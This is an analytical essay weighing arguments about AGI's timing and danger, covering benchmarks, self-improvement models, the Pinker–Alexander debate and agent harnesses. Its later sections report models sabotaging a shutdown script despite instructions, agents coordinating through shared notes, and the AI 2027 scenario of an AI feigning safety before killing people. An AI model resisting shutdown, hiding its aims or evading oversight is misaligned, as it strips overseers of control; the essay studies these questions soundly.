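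ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI, appeared in March 2025, when the best reasoning systems scored in single digits on it. A year later, Kirgis (2026) wrote in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached nearly 100% on the original version, and that models were improving rapidly on the second, which Chollet had expected to be much harder to game.

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 was released. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation gave OpenAI's newest model two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, both dated 3 September.

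The two scores come from different harnesses. ARC Prize makes comparisons with its Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. Its Provider Adapter harness lets the model use features that OpenAI designed for managing the record of the game so far. That record soon becomes large in a long game, and a player who loses track of earlier discoveries has to make them again. The 37-point gap therefore measures what OpenAI's software adds to the model.

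A sceptic can reasonably say that the engineers supplied part of the intelligence. But people will use the model together with such software, so the higher score may better predict what the product can do. Even the lower score is a very large gain in six months on a test built to resist memorisation. One reader of Newport's essay cited these games as evidence against his claim that many key innovations are still missing. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

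Mathematics has followed a similar course. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems that can take specialists weeks and whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported in September 2026 that Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because in June 2026 Epoch cut the set from 50 problems to 43 as part of a revision that corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

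Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that the scores are too close to the maximum to separate better systems from worse ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests their designers expected to last for years now become saturated within months.

When models score near the maximum on a benchmark, predictions that they would fail at its tasks are shown to be wrong. The score is weaker evidence about other kinds of tasks, because a benchmark needs answers that a program can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks with such answers. An average score can also hide erratic behaviour. Kirgis describes a Claude model that worked out how to play tic-tac-toe on a shared whiteboard by sending commands to the app, but lost the game. In a study with colleagues at Princeton, he found that newer models got many more answers right but were hardly more likely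 to take the same steps when they repeated a task.

### A question without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues tested how well AI agents do research that a program cannot grade. They found two teams that had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the kind of data fed to a certain type of model. The researchers gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with $3,000 of model use, rented processors, internet access and six days. Members of the original teams then graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale.

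Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's co-authors had estimated a paper's chance of getting at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%. The agents did better at the engineering than most of the co-authors expected. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed processors, and the researchers had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the harness. Nine of the eleven co-authors who answered a question about this had predicted that the agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't fix.

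The agents' judgment was much worse. The one working on changed data tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, based on small tests. It then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, and stuck to that conclusion for the remaining 100-plus hours. The human reviewer called this a "huge leap". Automatic reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

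When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own harness, most of the same faults appeared. Unlike in the original experiment, the agent spent its money too quickly. It used up the full $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for testing its best idea.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The study's leaders also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They released the reviews and the logs of one run so others can check their judgment. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do AI research.

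The standard was also very high, since few people could write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether Opus 4.8 matches an ordinary person at most tasks. It is more relevant to the claim that models will soon do the research needed to improve themselves.

### Can the models find the missing ideas?

When critics say that key ideas are missing, AI companies reply that the models will find them. Newport calls this a "warmed-over version" of a story that futurists have told since the 1960s. He is right that the argument is old. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But the argument's age does not make it wrong, and it depends on quantities that researchers have begun to measure.

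Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the loop as an economic model. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms, so that doubling A halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. A higher A gives more capable models, and these help researchers raise A further. Let E be the percentage by which a 1% rise in A increases the yearly improvement in A, while the number of researchers and the computing power stay the same. It has two parts:

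E = (direct effect of A on discovery) + (effect of A on capability) × (effect of capability on discovery)

The direct effect is usually well below 1, because researchers find the easy ideas early. The product describes the help from better models. The loop keeps accelerating on its own only if E is greater than 1.

Suppose the first doubling of A takes a year. If E is 0.8, the next two doublings take about 1.15 and 1.32 years, so progress slows unless the company adds people or chips. If E is 1.2, they take about 0.87 and 0.76 years, and the times keep shrinking so fast that, under the formula, infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years. In reality E would fall as something else ran short, but there could be a great deal of progress first.

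Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong. Even if machines do all the research, progress can slow down when new ideas become harder to find fast enough. But the loop can also speed up while people still do part of the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic for overlooking this possibility. (METR is a research group that measures what AI systems can do.)

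Anthropic has published the most direct figures on how much of its AI research and development its models do. In September it announced that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works without people. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, where Claude does at least large portions of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

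To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal messages and records from July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into 542 groups at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI assess AI work and the lack of a standard method.

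Even if the grades are accurate, they measure who does the work rather than how much faster it gets done. The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change in ability. If many tasks were just below the line between AL3 and AL4 in February, a modest improvement would move them all across it. Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These findings are compatible, because the slow parts of a process limit its overall speed. Suppose a process requires two computations that each use 50 units of compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 55, so the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that one computation could at most double the original efficiency. The Decoder reports that checking code by hand has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

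The time experiments take can also limit how fast research progresses. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher choosing which idea to test next. If nearly all ideas are bad, a researcher who always picks a good one is at most ten times as fast as one who picks a good one a tenth of the time, because each test takes both of them equally long. The same limit applies in purely digital work, but Luuk accepts that tests there can be far quicker, so progress can be too. AI research is mostly digital, but a large training run can still take weeks.

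### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Let x be the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one more point on the index. With the direct effect of A rearranged into the first factor, their condition becomes:

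1 × 6.5 × x > 1, so x > 0.15

Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, which puts the return to research at 1. A model gains 6.5 index points when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. The loop would therefore sustain itself if each point made research at least 15% (1/6.5) more productive.

One estimate of the actual value comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, but in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so the loop would not sustain itself.

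Cunningham and colleagues point out that the fourfold figure is probably too high, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. A lower figure would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each additional point has probably been growing. The calculation also leaves out revenue from better models, which pays for more chips.

The threshold is uncertain. The paper collects estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. If we assume a tenfold gain instead of a threefold one and change nothing else, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, and the estimated 9% exceeds it. But research effort may have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. The paper's conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but the data are also consistent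 with a self-sustaining loop.

Self-improvement might also stay narrow. Models could become much better at tasks with a clear score, such as making training code run faster, without getting better at choosing research questions. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term. The agents that could repair crashed processors but couldn't abandon a bad idea had this mix of strengths and weaknesses. Narrow progress could still lead to broader abilities, for example if an agent trying only to raise a score discovered a way for models to keep learning after training.

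### "Not by this method", "not soon" and "never"

The claim that machines will never be generally intelligent has the least support. Human brains are physical systems, so anyone who makes this claim needs to explain why no machine could do what a brain does. A reader replying to Newport offers an explanation that goes back to the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. According to the argument, people can see that the statement is true, so human thought is more than a set of rules.

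But we can see that the statement is true only if we know that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about rules as complicated as those that might describe a brain. A machine also doesn't need to prove every truth to match people. The same reader concedes that a machine that merely made fewer mistakes than people could outperform them at most economically valuable work, which is how OpenAI defines AGI.

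LeCun, Marcus and Chollet mainly argue that the current method will not produce general intelligence. None of them thinks that machine intelligence is impossible, and LeCun and Chollet have both founded companies to pursue it by other routes. If the current method means training ever larger networks to predict text, the sceptics have a good case. The companies that build language models have in effect conceded it by adding reinforcement learning, tools and elaborate harnesses. But these additions make the sceptics' claim less reassuring. A future AGI might combine a language model with a code interpreter, a long-term memory and some method of continuous learning. Marcus could then fairly say that he was right, but that would not make the system less dangerous.

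Whether AGI is coming soon depends on the definitions of "AGI" and "soon". The failed research papers and the estimate of 9% are evidence that AI systems could not yet take over AI research in mid-2026. But the leap on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a present weakness may not last even a year. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration is, but concludes that the possibility justifies preparing now. The evidence supports "not yet" much better than a confident "not in the next few years". Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with newer models and more papers. If human experts accept what the newer models write, the claim that AGI is not coming soon will be much harder to defend.

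## The argument that intelligence brings neither power nor a wish for it

Steven Pinker argues that even if a company built a system that outperformed people at most intellectual tasks, the system need not be dangerous, because intelligence would neither give it the means to take over the world nor make it want to. He made this argument in his letter to Scott Alexander of 26 September 2026. Alexander replied soon afterwards, and Pinker returned to the subject at much greater length on 23 November. They disagree first about what "intelligence" means.

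### Is intelligence a quantity?

Pinker's first argument, which Alexander quotes and then answers, is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as "a quantity of power". He says they extrapolate from animals to dull people, then to clever people, and finally to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it has to learn about the world through observation and experiment, not just by thinking harder.

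New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) traces Pinker's view to his research on regular and irregular verbs, which helps explain what he means by a mechanism. English speakers can produce "walked" with a rule (add -ed), but they have to remember "brought". Pinker treats these as separate mechanisms, so a better memory for irregular verbs wouldn't improve the rule, and a single score for "verb ability" would hide how the system works.

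Other critics object to the idea of a single scale of intelligence. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* notes that the psychologist Edwin Boring admitted in 1923 that intelligence, for testers, is what the tests test. The philosopher Tim Crane also rejects a single scale in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026).

Alexander replies that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6 and the series to pass human beings at some point. He compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* argues that no machine could be larger than a person, because size isn't one thing. A snake is long but not tall, and a bubble has a large surface but contains almost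 no matter, yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person.

The parody refutes the claim that a concept with several dimensions can't support comparisons. A machine that is better than people at every task that matters is more intelligent however we weigh the tasks. Today's models are far better than people at some tasks but worse at others. Alexander accepts this, but expects a system that keeps improving to overtake people eventually even at what it does worst. The cruise ship example doesn't support this prediction about progress.

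OpenAI's leaders have proposed a single number of their own. According to Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e intelligenza umana, oltre la logica del quoziente intellettivo* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested in November that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word, is the nearest thing to a model's IQ. Lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and current models score below 0.8. (Perplexity normally means the exponential of the average loss, which can't be less than 1, so these figures are probably the loss itself or something close to it.)

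A fall from 0.91 to 0.8 is only about 12%, but models at those two values differ enormously in what they can do. The measure also has a lower limit, because nobody can perfectly predict what a person will write next. So a model's "intelligence" can be a valid quantity even if it cannot grow forever and its size is a poor guide to its effects.

### What a general factor shows

Alexander also argues that intelligence behaves like a single quantity in practice. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, g, which is the basis of IQ tests. Put every test on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A simple model of the scores is then:

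score of person i on test j = λⱼ × gᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the person's level on the general factor, λⱼ is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and eᵢⱼ is everything else, such as a special talent or a bad night's sleep. If g also has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to e, then g accounts for λⱼ² of the variance on the test. For a test with λ = 0.9, that is 81%, and two such tests have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

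Alexander cites studies that found similar patterns in rats, in primates and across species, and suggests that the factor may be a simple function of the number of neurons. How the neurons are organised must matter as well, because an African elephant has about three times as many as a person. Nearly all of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a part of the brain best known for coordinating movement.

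For AI, Alexander relies on *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), in which Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared dozens of publicly available language models on standard tests. One component explained about 80% of the variance in the scores, and three explained about 97%. Alexander describes the first figure as the share explained on "any benchmark", but it is the share for the whole set of tests taken together, so the share for a particular test can be lower. Even so, a model that is good at trivia is usually good at grammar and programming too.

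However, a general factor doesn't show that there is a general ability, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. If a mind had 100 unrelated mechanisms, each varying from person to person, and every test drew on a random 80 of them, two tests would share about 64. The correlation between the tests would then be about 64/80 = 0.8, and one factor would explain a little over 80% of the variance, even though the mind had only separate mechanisms. So Pinker's view and Alexander's 80% can both be right.

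The common cause may also lie outside the models, in how much developers spend. Ruan and colleagues compared small models with large ones, and spending more on computing power and data usually improves many skills together.

A correlation among scores also doesn't show that the scores will keep rising. In the invented example below, each new generation of a model takes two tests, A and B.

| Generation | Steady progress: A | Steady progress: B | Slowing progress: A | Slowing progress: B |
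|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 65 | 32.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 72.5 | 36.25 |

In both cases the score on B is half the score on A, so the correlation is perfect and one factor explains all the variance. But under steady progress the score on A rises by 20 points each time, while under slowing progress each gain is half the last one and the score never reaches 80. A general factor shows how skills vary together, but we have to look at the trend over time and what drives it to learn whether those skills will keep improving.

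Alexander makes that separate argument. He grants that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect this to happen just below human ability, and he can point out that Pinker doubted earlier models would improve as much as they did. This seems to me the better part of his reply, and it doesn't depend on g.

### Capability and power

An AI system that outperformed people on every test would not automatically control anything, just as a brilliant prisoner has very little power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base much of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on the distinction between capability and power. Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it a task, while power is the ability to change the world around it, which also takes money, machines, legal rights, access to computers and other people's cooperation.

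Narayanan and Kapoor point out that human power has grown enormously without a comparable change in the human brain. People 20,000 years ago were probably about as intelligent as we are, but they couldn't level a forest in a week or visit the Moon. Tools, accumulated knowledge and large organisations made the difference. AI is another such tool, so an AI system should be compared with people who have AI systems of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety work should concentrate on keeping capable systems from gaining power, for example by limiting their permissions.

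*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, lists a related argument from Pinker, who regards AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people produce as insurance against an apocalypse. A system that killed everyone would soon have nobody to repair the power lines.

Alexander answers in the same scorecard that people will hand the power over. He helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that Pinker quotes at the start of his November essay. In the scenario's darker ending, the AI waits until its makers believe they have made it safe. It brings cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a soaring stock market, and it covers the prairies with factories and solar panels. It kills nearly everyone only after that, when it no longer needs human engineers.

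This weakens the insurance argument, because dependence protects people only while it lasts. But the scenario also requires years of cooperation from governments, companies and workers, who would have many chances to notice a problem or refuse. The distinction between capability and power is therefore a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover by a clever program on a server, but it is much less reassuring about a system that people have already given bank accounts, laboratories and control of other machines.

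### Diminishing returns

The writer Richard Hanania adds that extra intelligence may bring smaller and smaller benefits. He published an article on these diminishing returns, which led to an email exchange with Pinker. In that exchange, he suggested that long arguments over g had primed people to imagine a single linear scale of intelligence that covers every species and machines too.

Weather forecasting shows how returns can diminish. Suppose that small errors in a forecast double every two days. Halving the error in today's measurements then makes the forecast useful for two more days. Making the measurements about a thousand times as accurate (2¹⁰ = 1,024) adds only 20 days. The same limit would apply to a superintelligence, which would need better instruments to gain even those 20 days.

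Further gains in intelligence may also become more expensive. Notes from the Circus quotes Altman's remark that a model's intelligence is roughly "the log of the resources used to train and run it". If that is right, each equal gain multiplies the resources needed by a constant factor. If that factor were ten, three gains would take a thousand times the original resources. Altman adds that the economic value of each gain grows extremely fast, which would make the expense worthwhile. Neither claim is an established law, but the first gives Hanania some support and the second contradicts him.

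Contests work differently from forecasts, because a player only has to be better than the opponent. In the Elo system for rating chess players, the expected score of a player who is d points ahead is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess, a lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The stronger player's moves may be only slightly better, but small advantages add up over a game. The starting position also matters, since even a perfect player left with only a king cannot beat a beginner. Chess thus illustrates both sides of the dispute, and the question is whether people and machines would enter a real struggle with equal resources.

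### Where thought is enough and where it isn't

Pinker's claim that knowledge requires observation and experiment holds for only some tasks. Mathematics is the clearest exception, since finding a proof requires no laboratory. In October 2026, according to Zvi's *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, which took an average of about three hours of heavy computing per problem. OpenAI warned that the results without a formal, machine-checked proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

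Checking can be slow even here. In November a mathematician at Anthropic said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems, while working with Claude. Common Dreams noted that the claim remained unverified.

Medicine is near the other extreme. Suppose a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials. A machine that thinks a thousand times as fast would finish the thinking in less than a day, but the trials would still take eight years. Researchers can run several trials at once, but they can't find out in a week whether a pill is safe to take for five years.

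Computation can sometimes replace experiments. Determining a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years, while Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can often predict it accurately within minutes. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined over several decades. Pinker could fairly cite this as evidence that the observations had to come first. Alexander could reply that those observations now exist, and that nobody knows how many other discoveries could be made from data people have already collected.

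How far the need for experiments limits the danger depends on what a hostile system would have to do. Designing a new weapon or building robot factories would take a lot of slow physical testing. Breaking into computers takes very little, because a failed attempt usually does the attacker no harm and the result is known at once. The need for experiments is therefore a strong reply to the fear that a machine could quickly devise a perfect plan to kill everyone just by thinking, but a weak reply to fears about cyberattacks.

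### Where a wish for power might come from

Pinker made his argument about motive before the exchange with Alexander, writing in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In his view, intelligence finds ways to reach a goal that comes from somewhere else. Humans want status and territory because natural selection favoured ancestors who competed for them. Since nobody breeds software that way, he sees no reason to expect it to share those desires. IT之家 reports that he also says in his letter that doom scenarios rest on confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate.

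Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun argued similarly in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). LeCun often mentions orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and show little interest in ruling over one another.

The argument is right that a system can be intelligent without being ambitious, as chess programs that can beat every human player show. But evolution may still influence language models, because they learned from text written by humans, who are products of evolution. That text is full of ambition, revenge and people begging for their lives, and a model can reproduce such behaviour even though it did not evolve itself.

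The writer Robert Wright says in a conversation with Mounk, *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, that training a large language model resembles evolution as much as it resembles learning. Training keeps whatever earns a good score, much as evolution kept whatever left descendants. Developers choose the score and don't usually reward dominance, so the outcome can be quite different from that of evolution. But they can't be sure they have rewarded only what they intended.

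Pinker also objects that a machine that turned people into paperclips would have to be brilliant enough to overpower humanity yet too stupid to realise that its owners didn't want this. But a system can understand an intention without acting on it, just as a taxpayer who uses a loophole usually knows what the legislators meant.

### Instrumental convergence

The main reply to Pinker doesn't assume that machines inherit any desire for power. Steve Omohundro gave an early version of it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence. The claim is that very different goals give a capable system the same reasons to seek resources and avoid being shut down. Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, stresses that this requires no consciousness and no wish to dominate, only competence directed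 at a goal. In steps:

1. The system has a goal and chooses the actions that it predicts will best achieve it.
2. For most goals, it will achieve more if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources.
3. A capable enough system will work this out.
4. Nothing else that the system cares about outweighs these advantages.
5. So it will resist being shut down and will try to gain resources, whatever its goal is.

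A small calculation shows the appeal of the second step. Suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, the best one will require staying on three times out of four. If staying on lets the agent choose among 99 outcomes, the chance rises to 99%. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

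But those results concern agents that choose perfectly and have goals picked at random, and developers don't pick goals at random. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the argument in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that even an agent with random desires would tend to preserve those desires, leave less to chance and favour having more choices later. He didn't find a general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and he concluded that the argument supports predictions of catastrophe only weakly.

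The fourth step is open to the objection that it assumes a system obsessed with a single goal. An editorial note by IT之家 points out that the story of the paperclip machine makes this assumption. We can write the choice as an inequality. Let V be the value the system places on finishing its task, p the chance that someone will switch it off first, and c the weight it gives to not interfering with the switch. If disabling the switch removes the whole risk, it disables the switch only when:

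p × V > c

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is known for the remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun replied in a 2019 debate that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself. With V = 1 and p = 0.1, the coffee robot leaves the switch alone as long as c is more than 0.1. But if V is a million, because the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, c has to exceed 100,000. A modest concern for obedience is therefore enough for small, finite tasks but not for a goal without limits.

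So the objection succeeds against the claim that every capable system must seek power. The important question is whether developers can build systems that reliably give enough weight to human control, including in situations that never came up in training. Pinker's letter recommends careful engineering for roughly this purpose, but developers still have to solve the problem, and the fact that software didn't evolve doesn't solve it.

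Brown, in *Screaming in a windowless van*, reports a technical version of the objection. Older systems learned to play games by reinforcement learning, and it made some sense to say that they "wanted" to win. On this view, people formed their fears around those systems, before language models, which worked differently. The history is fair, but companies now use reinforcement learning on language models too. That training doesn't prove that a model has one overriding goal, but it makes the contrast with older systems much less sharp.

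Arepo (2026) makes a broader attack in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that people have used the term too loosely for it to predict anything, and that on the best available reading it describes the behaviour of AI poorly. Arepo also criticises using the idea to explain the break-in at Hugging Face. The complaint about vagueness has some force. An agent that requests more disk space and an agent that steals money are both "acquiring resources", but only the second is a threat. A useful prediction would have to state how far a system will go, and against what opposition.

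### An experiment with a shutdown script

Researchers at Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, tested the prediction about shutdown. They gave a model a series of simple mathematics problems on a computer where it could run commands. Partway through, the model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. The shutdown script was an ordinary file that the model could edit. In one version of the test, the researchers instructed the model to allow the shutdown if it received such a warning.

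In Palisade's 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs despite that instruction. It typically replaced the script with a harmless one, so the shutdown never happened. Without the instruction, it sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. With only 100 runs, the true rate with the instruction could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

The behaviour looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, since the model removed an obstacle to its task. But its instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown conflicted. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind rewrote the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, including the task. The models they tested then stopped sabotaging the shutdown. This suggests that o3 gave priority to the wrong instruction,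 and is little evidence that it was determined to survive.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", meaning the secret pursuit of goals that people don't want, with the attempts of the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and at first believed that Nim was forming sentences. When he studied the video recordings, he found that Nim was often copying signs that his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming risks similar mistakes. They object that it relies on striking anecdotes, has weak theories and describes model behaviour in terms of human motives. They recommend clear hypotheses and proper control conditions.

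The shutdown test is better evidence than an anecdote by these standards. It includes a count of runs and a comparison between prompts, and anyone can check whether a script was edited. Its weak point is the phrase "shutdown resistance", which suggests a motive that the counts can't establish. The motive matters for predicting what a model will do, because a clearer instruction should fix a misunderstanding but might have no effect on a real drive to keep running.

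Palisade tested more models and prompts in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Some models still interfered with shutdown when explicitly told not to, in certain cases up to 97% of the time. Clearer and more emphatic wording changed the rate, as did mentioning the model's own survival. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules, even though models are supposed to treat that part of the input as more authoritative. Neither a simple misunderstanding nor a steady wish to survive explains that very well.

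## The argument that an agent is only a script calling a model

In Palisade's experiments, a model sabotaged a shutdown script. Strictly speaking, a language model can't edit a file. It wrote out a command, and an ordinary program ran it. Some sceptics think this removes most of the mystery from agents and, with it, most of the danger. The program, or harness, can be very short:

```
text = goal + list of tools
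repeat until the budget runs out:
    action = model(text)
    if action is "finished": stop
    result = run(action) if permitted(action), otherwise "not allowed"
    text = text + action + result
```

Suppose the goal is to find out why a website is down. The model's first output might be a command to open the server's log. The harness runs the command, adds the log to the text and calls the model again. The log shows that the disk is full, so the next output is a command to list the largest files. The agent affects the outside world only on the fifth line, when the harness runs a command.

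A reader commenting on Newport's essay concludes that these programs are just scripts, as programmers used to call them, and that "There is no 'agent' in there." The full argument goes like this:

1. The model keeps no state between calls. Each call uses the same fixed numbers, and the output depends only on the text that the harness sends.
2. The model starts nothing. If no program calls it, it does nothing.
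3. The model can do only what the harness permits.
4. So any agency belongs to the people who wrote the script and chose the permissions.

The premises are close to the truth about a model on its own, but adding a harness changes a good deal.

### Memory, starting and permission

The model retains nothing between calls, but the harness keeps the growing text and sends it back each time. A loop that has run for six hours therefore works from a six-hour record. Similarly, a computer has memory even though its processor holds very little data at any moment. When the record gets too long, the harness can have the model write a summary, or the model can save notes in a file and open them later.

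Such notes can outlast the run that produced them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that should have worked separately but made contact with each other. This usually began when one agent left a note on a shared system for its own later use, and other agents found it.

Noah Smith relied on the second premise in 2023, when he wrote that a language model runs only when somebody types something. But any computer can start a program at a set time. A company could run the loop every morning with the goal of answering new emails, and a stranger's email could then set off actions that nobody at the company chose. The tools can also include one that starts another agent. If every new agent starts three more, one agent leads to 363 others after five rounds. A person still began the process, but that doesn't mean the person controls what happens afterward.

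The premise about permissions is true only of what the software actually permits, which may differ from what its owner intended because the code that checks permissions can have bugs. Permissions are also often much broader than the task requires. An agent allowed to run any command so that it can fix a program can also delete the program. An agent allowed to send messages can try to persuade someone with more authority to act for it.

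The conclusion confuses responsibility with prediction. If a company's agent causes damage, a court may well hold the company responsible, but this doesn't help anyone predict what the agent will do, which depends mostly on the model. The six lines above would work with GPT-2, the 2019 model that could not advise on a bear attack, but they would accomplish little. With Claude Opus 4.8, a similar loop ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed processors.

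*Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months*, an essay by a programmer with over 40 years' experience, argues that mechanical words for agents now mislead people more than human ones do, because the mechanical words hide what is happening. The programmer would prefer new words to either kind. "Script" fairly describes how an agent works, but it is a poor guide to what the agent can do.

### Compounding errors

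The early agents gave sceptics a better argument, which is that agents tend to fail at long tasks. AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released at the end of March 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop with internet access and a place to store notes. Users gave it goals such as researching a market or starting a business. It became famous within weeks, but it often repeated the same step or lost track of its goal, and rarely finished long tasks.

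Yann LeCun was giving talks that year with a formula that would explain this. Let e be the chance that any one step ruins the result, and suppose that the steps are independent. The chance of getting through n steps is then:

P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun applied the formula to the tokens in an answer and took it as a reason to abandon the design of language models. It applies equally well to an agent's actions, and the same arithmetic supported Saba's doubts about long plans. But the formula assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If the agent instead corrects nine errors in ten, e falls from 1% to 0.1%.

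| Steps | Success with 1% error per step | Success if the agent repairs nine errors in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

The length of task that the agent completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Coding agents have many chances to make such repairs, because a program that fails usually returns an error message. Nothing in LeCun's formula implies that the rate of unrepaired errors can't keep falling.

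Unreliable agents can also be dangerous. An employer can't use an agent that succeeds 0.7% of the time, but somebody who runs it against a thousand different targets can expect about seven successes. Those may be enough for an attacker if failures have no consequences and nobody notices them.

### How long a task can agents complete?

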